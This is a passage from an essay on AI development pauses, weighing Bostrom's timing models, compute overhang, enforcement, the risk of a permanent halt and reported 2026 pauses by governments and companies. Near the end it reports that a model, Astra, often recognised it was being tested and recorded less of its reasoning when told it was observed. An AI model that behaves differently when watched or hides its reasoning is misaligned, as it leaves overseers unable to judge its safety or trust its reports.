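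Jones asks, without answering, whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. He argues that companies acting alone will almost certainly take too much risk, because most of the harm would fall on others. The tax would also make powerful systems more expensive to build, which would probably delay them somewhat.

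## Could a deliberate delay backfire or never end?

The timing models assume that a single planner can choose the launch date. No government or company controls that date, and anyone who tries to change it may get a different delay from the one they wanted, or none at all. For this reason, Bostrom says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. The best date may be impossible to achieve, or achievable only by methods that could make the timing much worse.

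He lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most would lower the safety gain (Δp in the inequality), and some would also increase the losses from waiting (C).

### How a pause can do harm

A pause that binds only some developers leaves the others free to continue. Bostrom fears that the work would move to less scrupulous companies, less cooperative countries or secret programmes. If governments exempt national security, it could move into military projects, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent work on alignment. Few benefits may then be lost, because advanced AI arrives almost on schedule, but the risk can rise. Suppose a careful developer would launch at a 10% risk and a careless one at 25%, and the careful one has an 80% chance of launching first. The average risk is 13%. If a pause holds back only the careful developer and gives each an equal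 chance of launching first, the average rises to 17.5%. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, both developers would need almost three more years of work to bring the average back to 13%.

Accumulated computing power, often called a *compute overhang*, is a danger even if everyone obeys a ban on training stronger models. During the ban, factories may keep making chips and researchers may keep improving algorithms. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so after a five-year pause the same budget would buy about four times as much computing. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that, in computer vision, better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result about every nine months. If algorithms for advanced AI improved that quickly during the pause, lower prices and better algorithms together would make the same budget go about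 400 times as far.

Progress after the pause could then be very abrupt. Bostrom thinks this would be riskier than steady progress, partly because the world would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. Safety researchers would also have only months to study models that would otherwise have appeared over several years. An overhang therefore lowers the safety gain, but it also shortens the delay in benefits because developers catch up quickly. A five-year pause might postpone new medicines by only two or three years.

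Governments could reduce the jump by letting the limit rise gradually. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes one such limit, on the computing power a company may use to train a single model. But engineers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, which would weaken the limit. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and reportedly used a fraction of the computing power.

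A pause may also come too early. People might conclude that it was pointless and refuse to accept another one when it would help more. An early pause gives up about as much of AI's benefits as a late one, so the harm comes from reducing risk by less. If an early pause removes 1 percentage point of risk but lowers the chance of a later pause worth 4 points from 50% to 20%, it reduces the expected benefit of the later pause by 1.2 points, for a net increase in risk of 0.2 points.

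Supporters of an early pause reply that showing a pause is possible could make a later one more likely. They also doubt that anyone could stop development at exactly the right moment, since slowing down takes time. There may also be little time left in which to use political support saved for a later pause. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody intervenes. If the leading company fails to solve alignment during the rapid progress before then, Jurkovic thinks that in many cases only a pause or a severe slowdown within 6 to 12 months would avert catastrophe.

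Enforcement becomes harder the longer a pause lasts. A cutting-edge model now needs a huge number of chips in data centres, which inspectors can find. But if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, ordinary progress in hardware would bring the price back down in about seven to ten years. Dangerous systems might eventually run on home computers, and governments could then enforce the ban only by watching what people did on their computers.

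Bostrom warns that a control system strong enough to enforce a long pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. The chance that such a regime becomes permanent reduces the safety gained by pausing, and living under it would make the wait more harmful. A one-year pause on the largest training runs would need far less surveillance, so this objection applies mainly to pauses that last for decades.

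Bostrom describes how bad regulation can slow useful applications and occupy staff with paperwork without reducing the real dangers. He also thinks a pause could cause a recession, and that people with lower hopes for the future might then fight harder over what they have.

### A company, a country or the world

The risks depend on who pauses. A company that is ahead could use some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But such a pause can't last long. He says it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months.

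Even a pause of a few months could be worthwhile. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, a six-month pause removes about 1 percentage point and a two-month pause about a third of a point. For people now alive, the two pauses break even if they remove roughly 0.3 and 0.1 points respectively. If researchers could halve the risk in a year because they had a nearly finished system to study, a six-month pause would remove almost 6 points.

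Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, hopes a worldwide pause would last for decades, but recommends this kind of pause as a fallback if governments can't agree on one. Companies that take alignment seriously would agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead allowed. They would study systems just short of superintelligence, then release one just before the other companies overtook them. He calls this dangerous, but finds it hard to think of anything better if the race can't be stopped. He objects to the demand that careful companies stop immediately whatever their rivals do, because they would then have no plan if the race went on without them.

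Alexander's critics think he underrates unilateral pauses. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* puts the burden of proof on the people who keep building something that might kill everyone. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop training more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than defining one for the whole industry.

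Irving's version greatly reduces the danger of leaving advanced AI to careless developers. But the company would have to judge whether its rivals were really following. Irving admits that the evidence would be ambiguous and that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence.

A lead may also disappear faster as AI takes over more of the research. If OpenAI paused for a month today, Rodriguez writes, its competitors would gain about a month. But a competitor with AI that could do all its research might do several months' work in that time. Companies know this, and OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

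A national moratorium could last longer and would bind every company in the country, but development could continue abroad. People who want a pause disagree about whether a national one would help. *We're Not Ready* favours a worldwide pause backed by regulation, but is less certain that a partial one would be good. Bostrom says a government moratorium increases the risks of bureaucracy, of military control and of leaders using AI to seize power. He thinks officials acting on practical grounds would be more likely to lift the moratorium on time than a government responding to a mass movement that had made superintelligence taboo.

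A government could allow development only once a system met safety standards, instead of banning it for a set period. The delay would then last as long as the safety problem did. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, but he expects that officials would struggle to write precise enough criteria. Rodriguez also likes the idea but doubts that present tests can show that a model is safe. If no developer could ever meet the standard, it would amount to an indefinite ban.

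An international prohibition with effective inspections would prevent work from moving abroad and could include military projects. It is also the option most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. With weak inspections, work would continue in countries that refused to sign or in signatories' secret programmes. Bostrom suggests a smaller agreement for a time when American and Chinese projects are level. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI data centres were idle. This seems the most promising option when neither side has a lead that would let it pause alone, because it needs only limited enforcement and ends on a set date.

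### Could a pause become permanent?

A small chance of a permanent halt can cost more than the delay itself. Suppose the starting risk is 20% and a year's safety work would lower it to 18%. Launching then would give people now alive an average of about 1,150 years, while never launching would give them 40. The difference is 79% of the 1,400 years that a successful launch would bring. If q is the chance, in per cent, that the pause never ends, the year must remove at least

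0.53 + 0.79 × q percentage points

At current death rates, a year's delay breaks even if it reduces risk by 0.53 percentage points. A 1% chance that the halt becomes permanent raises that threshold to about 1.3 points. Because the year's work removes 2 points of risk, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of a permanent halt is below about 1.9%.

Some past bans were short, and others have lasted. Scientists began a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research in 1974 and soon lifted it. A 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a treaty ban in 1963, and many countries still forbid human cloning. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a complete phase-out. Building nuclear plants remained legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990.

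Opponents of a long pause argue that one on AI might also be extended, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe, since it might hide its intentions. They add that the longer the pause lasts, the more computing power builds up, which makes lifting it more dangerous. In 2023 one opponent estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end. Such restrictions could still be lifted eventually, so this range can't be used as a value for q.

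Bostrom suggests that people may postpone a launch each time the date arrives, like a swimmer who has resolved to go in but keeps balking at the cold water. Even if no individual does this, each new group of decision-makers may have its own reasons to wait, since they are seldom very old or very ill. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about it under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over the date.

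Competition also gives reason to doubt that a halt would be permanent. A country that broke a worldwide ban might become enormously rich, and governments have failed to eliminate even tax havens, where countries gain much less by refusing to cooperate. A pause that some countries violated would be less safe, but it would also be unlikely to last forever. Only a ban with very strong enforcement runs a serious risk of both becoming permanent and leading to tyranny.

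wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a halt could last without any enforcement. On this account, only two forces drive AI forward, the steady improvement of computer chips and the rapid growth of investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break the momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding, after which progress would depend on better chips alone. For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

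This is a more convincing case for a setback than for a permanent halt. If spending fell by 90%, cheaper chips would restore the lost computing power in about seven to ten years, even if investors never came back. The slump might also be milder than wolajacy fears, since companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause. And if investment collapsed, fewer new chips would accumulate during the pause, so opponents of a pause can't give full weight to both a severe AI winter and a massive compute overhang.

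In *Nothing Can Stop the AI Revolution*, Cowen expects AI development to survive a financial crash. He notes that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst in the early 2000s. He was unworried when an AI-focused hedge fund lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026. His examples are only partly relevant to a pause, because Amazon, eBay and Google were still free to improve their products after the crash.

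In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) sees little risk that AI development, once paused, would stay paused for an extremely long time. If advanced AI would be so valuable, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it. She compares the fear to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She also suspects that people who worry about a permanent halt have too little trust in future generations, who could decide for themselves when to restart.

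Her reply is strong against a halt that lasts forever, but people now alive could lose most of the benefits in a much shorter time. Suppose a halt lasts 50 years and safety work continues to cut a starting risk of 20% by 10% a year. At the death rates used earlier, between about half and two-thirds of people now alive would die before the launch. Average life expectancy for everyone now alive would be roughly 500 to 770 years, compared with 1,120 from launching immediately. On the impersonal view, the same halt is an improvement because it raises the chance of a good future from 80% to 95%, assuming a yearly existential risk of 0.1% from other causes. People who disagree about the danger of a long pause may therefore agree on how likely such a pause is but disagree about whose losses count.

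Grace also claims that restraining AI too little would be far worse than restraining it too much. She calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" by comparison, and adds that badly designed rules would often just slow development, which she also regards as a small harm. On the impersonal view, the timing models support her claim. In the earlier example, where the best wait is 29 years, waiting twice that long lowers the chance of a good future by only about 2 percentage points, while launching immediately lowers it by 16.

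The difference between launching too early and waiting too long is smaller for people now alive. With death rates that rise steeply as they age, their best wait is about eight years. Launching immediately loses about 80 years of average life expectancy, and waiting twice as long as the best wait loses about 50. Moderate overregulation is still the smaller mistake, but the loss is considerable.

### The pauses of 2026

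Several short pauses in 2026 give some evidence on whether anyone can start and end a delay. One was the June shutdown of Fable 5, which followed a US government order. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Anthropic's best models were off the market for twenty days, and that the government then restricted OpenAI's too. Liron Shapira, host of the YouTube channel Doom Debates, welcomed the ban as a precedent in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, although he thought the motives were bad and the government had handled it "like a clown show". Prakash Narayanan, his debate opponent, feared that such unstructured use of power could become a small tyranny.

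The episode shows that a government can restrict access to a model quickly and restore it within weeks. But the order covered only finished models. Stopping companies from training new ones would be a much bigger step, and would require inspectors to know what was running inside data centres.

That summer, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed the *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They warned that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole field. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. So many signatures are good evidence of worry inside the companies, and the request suggests that a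 coordinated pause was not yet practical.

In August 2026, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* described the most advanced work as "sort of paused". He compared it to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but admitted that AI companies had no formal agreement. OpenAI had paused its biggest training run to tighten security and do more testing after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The training run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026).

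OpenAI could therefore begin a pause and end it within weeks. It is less clear whether the pause made the launch much safer. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This suggests that a company under competitive pressure is more likely to end a pause too early than to let it go on forever.

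In September Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* quotes him as saying he had become convinced that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis quickly agreed. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier, according to Parekh.

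Governments were less willing. President Trump resisted calls for a slowdown, and Parekh summed up the response to Amodei's proposal as "Washington and Beijing pass". Senator Bernie Sanders, though, was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who worked on it. In November Jurkovic advised campaigners to focus on the companies and California's state government. Jurkovic thought lobbying the federal government for a pause would be worthwhile only after an incident about ten times as severe as the July attack on Hugging Face.

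Singal reports in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI also announced it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. This is closer to what Bostrom calls Phase 2, in which a developer holds back a system it already has. But it is still one company's decision about one model, and a competitor with a similar system would be free to release its own.
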